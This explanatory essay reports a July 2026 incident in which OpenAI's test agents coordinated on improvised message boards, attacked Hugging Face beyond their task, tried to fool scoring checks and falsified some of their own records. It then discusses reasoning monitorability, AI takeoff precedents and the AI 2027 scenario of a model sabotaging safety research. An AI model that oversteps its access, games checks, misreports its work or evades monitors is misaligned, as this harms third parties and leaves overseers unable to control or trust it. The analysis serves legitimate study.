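In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Within about five weeks, the people who investigated the break-in had more than a thousand detailed records of the agents' work, whereas historians waited 30 years to learn about the tactical warheads in Cuba. The records leave little doubt about what the agents did, but it is harder to establish why they did it, and harder still to tell what other AI systems would do.

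### From the attack to the reports

On 7 July OpenAI restarted its tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. By the evening of 8 July, some were leaving messages for others on an improvised message board. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and reached private data and source code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

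OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Both companies' investigations had also found the same outside storage account. These two matches were likely if OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack and very unlikely otherwise, so together they were close to a smoking gun. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

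OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a long report on 26 August. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

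### An unusually full archive

The investigators had a copy of the message board, which contained roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Hugging Face had separately reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs.

Wijk and colleagues could measure how complete their evidence was, which historians can seldom do. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They and OpenAI traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that these transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set. Using this set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and another six to an agent.

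The fuller set also changed the story by showing that agents had falsified some of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made the record of an action differ from what happened. These were all small tests and easy to spot, but more thorough falsification might leave no sign. OpenAI says in its technical report that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Either those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, or OpenAI's reviewers missed these cases.

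The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators checked what they could, but could not rule out that the assistants had misled them.

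OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, when most of the key events took place. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though they say they flagged any important removals. They also admit that a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgement calls. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report argued that an independent inquiry needs much wider access and full editorial control.

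### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release ran roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. The figure of 700 is approximate because it comes from the AI assistants' labelling of the transcripts.

The agents divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others used agreed words to pause or veto a plan. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the others. They also sometimes ignored one another's instructions and overwrote one another's work. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, but they did not run the experiments that would confirm this.

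Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part after deciding the activity was malicious. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

### Two accounts of the motive

An agent's motive here means the aim that best explains its actions, whether or not it has feelings or desires. In July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test would be scored.

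They base this partly on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The table shows how many of the 100 gave each reason in their written reasoning.

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring system or getting into it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
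| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI assistants judged that scoring was the main motive for about 60 of these agents, and that solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

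The order of events supports their account better than the table does. Some exercises could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings without doing the exercises. But they believed that a second check of their transcripts would reject any string obtained improperly, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. An agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to steal it, but it has a reason to find out how the check works. OpenAI was not actually running a second check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had.

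OpenAI found other evidence that does not depend on the agents' explanations. No model had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board. It does not show whether they wanted answers or information about the scoring, since a stuck agent could use either.

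Both accounts describe cheating, but they have different implications for prevention. Keeping the answers off the internet would have removed the agents' reason to attack if they attacked to get the answers, but it would have made little difference if Wijk and colleagues are right.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Historians judge a diary partly by when its author wrote it and who the author expected to read it. The agents' written reasoning is good evidence by both tests. They wrote it while they were acting, and they seem to have assumed that the scoring system would not read it. They put great effort into disguising their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no attempt to disguise their reasoning from the scoring system. Admissions that the author had no apparent reason to invent deserve more weight than excuses.

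A language model's written reasoning can leave out something that clearly influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

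For this reason, what the July agents wrote is better evidence than what they did not write. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving automated checks. Suppose an agent that meant to deceive people would write this down 30 per cent of the time, and an agent with no such aim would never do so. Finding it in writing would then prove the aim, but not finding it would multiply the odds that the agent had no such aim by only about 1.4.

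An agent also cannot report causes it has no access to, such as its training. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main July model, it found that the model had cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. The scoring had sometimes rewarded this. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, copied it instead and received full credit. An agent's written reasoning may correctly describe its plan without explaining why the model tended to make such plans. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, but this was outside the scope of the August investigation.

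Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models in March and found that they could not reliably control how they wrote their reasoning, even when told only to avoid certain words. Forkast reports that scores on a measure of such control rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as calling this a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the model through its reasoning.

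OpenAI tested Astra with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI as saying that even its standard tests found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier models. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the evidence that Astra can actively evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. The overview also reports no sign of coded messages hidden in ordinary text. Astra does some of its reasoning without writing it out. Some safety experts told Fortune they were more worried about future models than about Astra, because other companies might extend this design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

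These findings do not discredit the July records. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Astra was not involved in the attack. The main July model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had much less control over its reasoning than Astra. But the July model was trained differently from Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

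### Running similar agents again

In principle, researchers can restart a model from a saved copy, much as Lenski's team revived frozen bacteria, and count how often it behaves the same way. They can also change one condition at a time. After the attack, OpenAI did something similar by building a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym exercises. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product could cut the rate to less than a hundredth. This suggests that the July setting mattered a great deal, though OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and far more agents work in ordinary use than in any test.

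A result for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But monitors get less information from Astra's reasoning, so its violations may be harder to spot.

The July events also included an unplanned replay. On 6 July OpenAI erased an earlier message board, and on 8 July agents created two new ones, the second apparently without knowledge of the first. This suggests that the messaging was a robust process, at least for that model in that setting. But OpenAI had trained the model during weeks when agents were already using such boards, so the new boards were not independent of the old one, just as Belgium's industrialisation was not independent of Britain's.

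### From one incident to a general tendency

The 700 attackers were not independent trials, because nearly all were copies of one model and they were reading the same messages. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board, so the participation rate is very high or very low depending on which agents we count.

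It also matters how many similar tests ended without an attack. Suppose one theory gives a test like July's a 1 in 2 chance of leading to an attack, and another gives it 1 in 100. If there had been only one such test, the attack would favour the first theory by a factor of 50. If there had been 100 and the other 99 were uneventful, the evidence would overwhelmingly favour the second. Records of repeated tests include the number of uneventful ones, which even a well-documented account of a single incident cannot provide.

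The incident refutes the claim that agents need human direction to organise an attack of this size. OpenAI's technical report also describes earlier and later incidents that make the break-in harder to dismiss as a freak event. In May, agents in training had already used a message board and reached the internet without permission. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own systems, though they used material that earlier agents had left behind. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards too. These cases are good reason to expect more such behaviour when agents have similar abilities and weak safeguards, but they do not establish how often it would occur in ordinary use or in models trained in other ways.

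The July attack was only partly a loss of control, in which people cannot correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI failed to stop the attack because it did not know about it. On 27 June, its staff had noticed similar activity in a test and decided that they did not need to end the test. After Hugging Face withdrew the agents' access, some agents wrote that they would wait for it to return. As with the near misses of 1962, we know how far events went but not what would have happened next. We cannot tell from the July records how often agents would resist people trying to shut them down.

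## Human evolution and economic growth as precedents for AI takeoff

The investigators of the July break-in had records of a past event. An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI systems speed up AI research. Nobody knows whether one will occur. A future event leaves no traces in the present, so Cleland's asymmetry does not help forecasters.

Forecasters have to rely on other evidence. They can study mechanisms, such as how better AI affects the speed of research, and look for precedents. They can also check for early signs that a takeoff has already begun. Two precedents come up often in writing about AI: the evolution of human intelligence and the long-run growth of the world economy.

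### When a resemblance counts as evidence

Currie uses the kiwi to explain reasoning by analogy. The kiwi is a flightless bird that forages for grubs at night, sleeps in a burrow and relies on smell more than sight. It inherited its feathers and eggs from ancestors it shares with other birds, but its reliance on smell needs a different explanation. Some nocturnal mammals also depend more on smell and touch than on sight, and they and the kiwi evolved this trait separately in the same dark conditions on the forest floor. Biologists can therefore use the mammals as evidence that those conditions favoured a good sense of smell in the kiwi.

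This works only if the cases are independent. A badger and an otter might both have a keen nose because their common ancestor had one. The causes of the result in one case must also be present in the other, or the resemblance is a coincidence.

Both conditions are hard to meet in the case of AI takeoff. Language models learn from human writing, so their abilities depend partly on human evolution and history. A company that trains AI models also has little in common with the savanna where early humans evolved or the cotton mills of the Industrial Revolution, so anyone arguing from precedent has to say exactly which causes the cases share.

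### The returns to better brains

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about these precedents for years, most famously in a long online debate in late 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues from the fossil record that if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But roughly 3.2 million years separate early *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Brain size rose at a constant or slightly increasing rate over that period.

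He then imagines replacing natural selection, a fairly steady outside pressure, with a mind that redesigns itself. If steady pressure produced steady gains, pressure that increases with each gain should produce accelerating gains.

Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is the energy that brains use. A human brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy. If further thinking had been of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy would have led our ancestors to evolve smaller brains with the same abilities. Instead the human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky compares this to people spending more on lighting when it becomes cheaper, and infers that better brain designs made extra thinking more worthwhile.

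Selection for intelligence may have intensified as hominids came to compete more with their wits, so steady progress over time could hide falling returns to each unit of selection. Yudkowsky answers this objection with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With s at 1 per cent and a population of 10,000, the chance is 2 per cent and the spread takes about 1,800 generations. With s at 0.01 per cent, the chance is 1 in 5,000 and the spread takes about 184,000 generations (about 4.6 million years). Mutations with such small benefits would hardly have spread at all, so the benefits cannot have dwindled to almost nothing.

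This puts a lower limit on each mutation's reproductive benefit, which is not the same as how much it improved thinking. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone wanted to mate with the cleverest person, a very slight edge in intelligence could have led to many extra children. An AI system working on a hard scientific problem would get no such extra benefit from a slight edge. He also accepts that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in very recent evolution, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

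### Culture as a rival explanation

Hanson has long held that humans surpassed other primates mainly because they could copy and accumulate what others had learned. No single person developed farming or electricity. If culture explains most of the human advantage, the contrast between people and chimpanzees is much weaker evidence of what a better brain can do alone. The gain may also have been a one-off, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once.

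Yudkowsky raises this objection himself. His main answer is that people may have barely crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge. We pass it on slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills. The objector can reply that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky then asks why, if so, the printing press had such large effects. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

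Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the leap humans made through culture is no reason to expect a similar one in AI. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on their learning, they could suddenly improve much faster than genetic change allowed. AI training, however, already keeps what a model learns. Pope's argument is weaker for today's agents, which usually lose what they learn during a task when it ends. The July agents got around this by leaving messages and files for one another.

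In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled the evolution of human brain size by calculating how much energy an individual should spend on its brain at each age, given the problems it faces. In the model, brains and bodies of human size evolved when about 60 per cent of those problems came from the environment, 30 per cent from cooperation and 10 per cent from competition between groups. Competition between individuals was unimportant. Large brains also evolved only when individuals kept benefiting from further improvements in their skills, which the researchers thought culture might explain.

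These results suggest Yudkowsky and Hanson may both be partly right. Returns to intelligence may have stayed high because there was always more to learn from other people. If so, the fossil record supports predictions about minds in a growing culture better than predictions about a single system improving itself in isolation.

González-Forero's later work is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument. In a 2024 version of the model, brains grew because the genes that enlarged them also affected the development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries, and selection acted on the follicles rather than directly on brain size. If that happened in our ancestors, the energy their brains used is poor evidence of how much they benefited from extra thinking. Like any simulation, this one is evidence only to the extent that it includes the causes that mattered.

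### Why we would see success in any case

In a 2012 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined another weakness in evolutionary arguments: the evolution of intelligence on earth may not show that intelligence is fairly easy to produce. Whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, everyone who asks how often it arises lives on a planet where it did. The observation that it arose on our planet has the same probability under both hypotheses, so by the law of likelihood it favours neither. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that our own existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers.

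The same selection effect can distort the evidence about brain growth. Even if most lineages hit sharply diminishing returns and stopped, anyone studying the question would belong to a lineage that had not. We would therefore find an unbroken record of improvement in our own ancestry, however rare such records were.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem. Crows and octopuses solve some difficult problems, and their abilities evolved largely separately from ours. People would exist to ask the question even if crows were stupid, so the cleverness of crows is evidence that some of the steps towards intelligence are not extremely hard.

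Timing offers another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in which intelligent life requires several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spaced roughly evenly, even if some are much harder than others. If n such steps fit into a habitable period of length T, the average interval between them is T/(n + 1), and so is the average time left after the last one. If the earth will be habitable for 5.5 billion years in all and has about a billion left, n is about four or five.

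The human line split from that of chimpanzees perhaps seven million years ago. With five hard steps, the chance that any given pair of neighbouring steps came within seven million years of each other is about 0.6 per cent. So under the model, human evolution since the split is unlikely to have included two hard steps. It could easily have included one, because observers should appear soon after the final step.

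In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues argued that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may have evolved without much luck once the earth's surface became suitable, for instance once the air held enough oxygen. An innovation that looks unique may have arisen several times and survived only once, as Vermeij suggested, or the first lineage to acquire it may have kept others from doing so. On this view, much of the time that intelligence took to evolve was spent waiting for geological changes. Engineers don't have to wait for such changes, so we could infer little from the delay about how hard AI is to build.

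### From selection to goals

Some writers use human evolution to predict what AI systems will want, as well as how fast they will improve. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it did not produce people who want as many descendants as possible. It gave people a liking for sweet food, which once guided our ancestors to energy, but people now make sweeteners with no calories. It also gave them sexual desire, but they invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers who train an AI system to behave well cannot count on getting one that wants to behave well, especially once it has options it did not have in training.

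Pope had already objected to this comparison in 2023. Selection acted on genes, which set the brain's basic rewards and how it learns. People then acquired their values during their lifetimes, and selection could not correct those values as they formed. AI training repeatedly adjusts the model itself in response to its behavior. Pope thinks this is more like one person's learning over a lifetime, and people do tend to value things that have rewarded them.

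Pope's objection is good by Currie's standard, because it identifies a cause that the two cases do not share. But Yudkowsky and Soares need only part of the analogy. A single case is enough to show that selecting for one result can produce creatures that pursue another, though not how often training would do the same.

Evidence from AI training bears more directly on that question. The main July model cheated, so OpenAI's training failed to produce the intended behaviour. But this does not confirm the evolutionary argument, because the failure came partly from training that sometimes rewarded cheating, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble even when developers reward the right things.

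### Growth as a series of jumps

Hanson prefers economic history as a precedent. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argues that people who reason from the details of a case forget how quickly errors accumulate, and should instead start from how similar cases turned out. He counts perhaps four times when growth jumped to a faster rate: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

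In a 2000 paper, Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the shift to industry multiplied it by about 60. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. In 2008, Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most.

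Yudkowsky thinks these forecasts are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, and two ratios are a very small sample. The jumps are also not independent, since industry grew up in societies that farming had made possible. His main complaint is that people choose different reference classes, and he writes that such arguments end with each side saying "I'm taking my reference class and going home." The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, chose the steady improvement of computer chips, while someone else chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have always been wrong.

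He also borrows a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made of forecasters in the 1970s. They had relied on a past relationship between inflation and unemployment, which shifted when the policy behind it changed. The rate at which chips improved under human engineers might likewise change if faster minds took over the design. Popper's warning about projecting trends also applies.

### Growth as a smooth acceleration

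Other researchers see a continuous process in the same history, in which more people have more ideas, better methods feed more people, and growth speeds up. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Its median path went to infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model must fail at some point, not as a literal forecast. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than the model suggests.

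Growth stopped accelerating partly because richer families began to have fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restore the old feedback, because an economy can turn extra output into more computers, which could do the work of extra people. He thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the world economy would grow by 30 per cent a year at some point this century. In 2023 he modelled the change in more detail. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of it.

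Ben Garfinkel criticised the historical part of this argument in 2020. Published estimates of the world's population for dates as early as 5000 BC are little better than guesses. He argued that we cannot tell from the data whether growth accelerated smoothly or was slow with a few abrupt changes, above all the Industrial Revolution. A smooth acceleration would be evidence for a general feedback between people and ideas. If growth instead jumped a few times, each jump may have had its own causes, and historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, the best-documented jump.

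Garfinkel's criticism weakens Roodman's curve more than it weakens Davidson's mechanism. Even if early growth was irregular, better technology might still speed up research today, and measuring that effect doesn't require Stone Age data.

### The equation that decides the matter

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out how to measure it. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing to train. Hold the number of researchers and the supply of computing fixed. In the simplest case,

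growth rate of A = c × A^(ε − 1)

where c is a constant. The symbol ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when A rises by 1 per cent. If ε is below 1, each gain makes the next proportional gain slower. If it is above 1, each gain makes the next one faster. The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took 18 months.

| ε | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
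|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 months | 25 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |

In the last row, the doublings never add up to more than 36 months, however many there are. Yudkowsky once used the same series to illustrate what might happen if chip designers ran on the chips they were improving. A real process would eventually stop, but it could go through many doublings first.

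In most industries ε is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. Technology has kept advancing only because the number of researchers has kept rising. AI adds a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of its two links. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct effect of past progress is 0.4 and the links are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8, and progress fades. If the weaker link rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress accelerates. The loop can therefore exist without causing an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

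The links can also weaken. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast AI programmers can at most double the researchers' pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. An algorithm may also be close to its limit. Software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could then speed up for a while and stop, or speed up only in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics.

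In a similar calculation for the whole economy, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that growth becomes explosive once AI performs only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. But the calculation assumes that more of what AI does can make up for a shortage of what only people can do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues think such bottlenecks are in fact important, and that AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly to overcome them. If AI performed just over 13 per cent of tasks, growth could also take decades to become dramatic. The 13 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that explosive growth is possible than that it is near.

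### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for AI research from three quantities. They assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, because both have been tripling each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. Nobody has properly measured the third quantity, the gain in research productivity from each point on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, 6.5 times this gain must exceed 1, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

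To see how close the present figure is to the threshold, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain. The staff probably overestimated. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

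The conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile. The 9 per cent figure is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise it. Some algorithmic gains also appear only when models are trained with more computing, so better algorithms might achieve less if the supply of chips stopped growing.

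Two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Looking for early signs

Fast progress is not a reliable sign that the feedback has become self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. A ratio above 1 means that a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Spending more on computers and staff can speed up progress without changing the ratio, and when the ratio first rises above 1, progress may accelerate too slowly to notice.

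Measurements at a single company could also miss the change. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies produces 0.7 units in that company's next model and 0.4 units in its rival's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Neither company's feedback is self-sustaining alone, but the combined ratio is 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1. Burtsev also finds that the time needed to build each new model limits how fast amplification can go, and that amplification can end as the remaining improvements become harder.

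Some of the signs that companies report are therefore ambiguous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI that can build its own successors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A rise like that is likely whether the total elasticity is 0.8 or 1.1, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model chose better than human researchers in 64 per cent of a set of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. This result is more informative, because choosing what to try next is one of the skills that might otherwise limit the feedback loop.

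METR ran a more direct test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. This fits the argument of *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that may quickly pick the apples on the lower branches but still leave the higher ones to people.

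The contest started the agents after the easy gains had been made, so its results may understate what they could do on newer problems. A better test would measure whether each generation of models adds more to research than the last. Companies could help by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for their own research. No public figures exist for the last. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without the amounts, outsiders cannot put that growth into the equation.

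## The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It specifies which company gets there first, in which month, and how everyone else responds, details that an equation for self-accelerating AI research leaves out. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and wrote the story with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. The story starts in 2025, so readers can already check its early events against what happened.

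### From clumsy agents to a committee vote

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026, this help makes its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. They improve 3 times as fast in January 2027 with a model called Agent-2, which Chinese spies steal a month later. In March, Agent-3 programs better than the best humans, and does it faster and at lower cost. It reasons partly in strings of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. Research is 10 times as fast as it would be without AI by June and 50 times as fast by September, when a single copy of Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human.

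OpenBrain wants an honest model, but its training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and it can check honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success and treating the rules as obstacles. It sabotages some safety research and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Staff find suggestive but inconclusive evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo about it. In October 2027, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

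In the first ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the American government. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a deal between themselves, disguised as a peace treaty, and in mid-2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons. In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, shut the model down and build a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, although much of the power belongs to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

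Whether humanity survives therefore depends on whether two people change their votes, which makes the ending highly contingent. But the two endings are not equally good guides to what would happen, and having two doesn't make them equally likely. Kokotajlo's group wrote the first by repeatedly asking what would come next, without aiming at any particular result. They wrote the second by looking for a route from the same starting point to a good outcome, which they found harder.

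### Illustration or prediction

A scenario describes one way that events could go, while a forecast gives a probability. A fire drill with the east staircase blocked can be worth holding even if nobody thinks a fire is likely to start there. Criticising the drill as a bad forecast would be a mistake, and so would treating it as evidence about the east staircase.

Kokotajlo's group wrote that their goal in AI 2027 was "predictive accuracy" and called the story their best guess, but they also described it as one of many possible futures. Alongside the story, they published probability distributions for some of the dates. In those distributions, 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode), but their medians were later. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, and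 less in every later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029 and there is a 72 per cent chance that the milestone comes after 2027.

Many readers seem to have missed this. In November 2025 the group added a note near the top of the page to clarify that they did not know when such AI would arrive and that 2027 was only the year they had thought most likely.

### Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters

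Training in forecasting does not reliably protect people from being persuaded by detail. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

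This cannot be right, because every future that includes both events also includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. They found it again when they asked about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption. The analysts gave the fall a probability of 0.22 per cent by itself and 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. The invasion and the price rise each gave the analysts a reason for an event that otherwise seemed unmotivated. No analyst saw both versions of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. A reader of AI 2027, like the group that heard about Poland, sees only the more detailed version.

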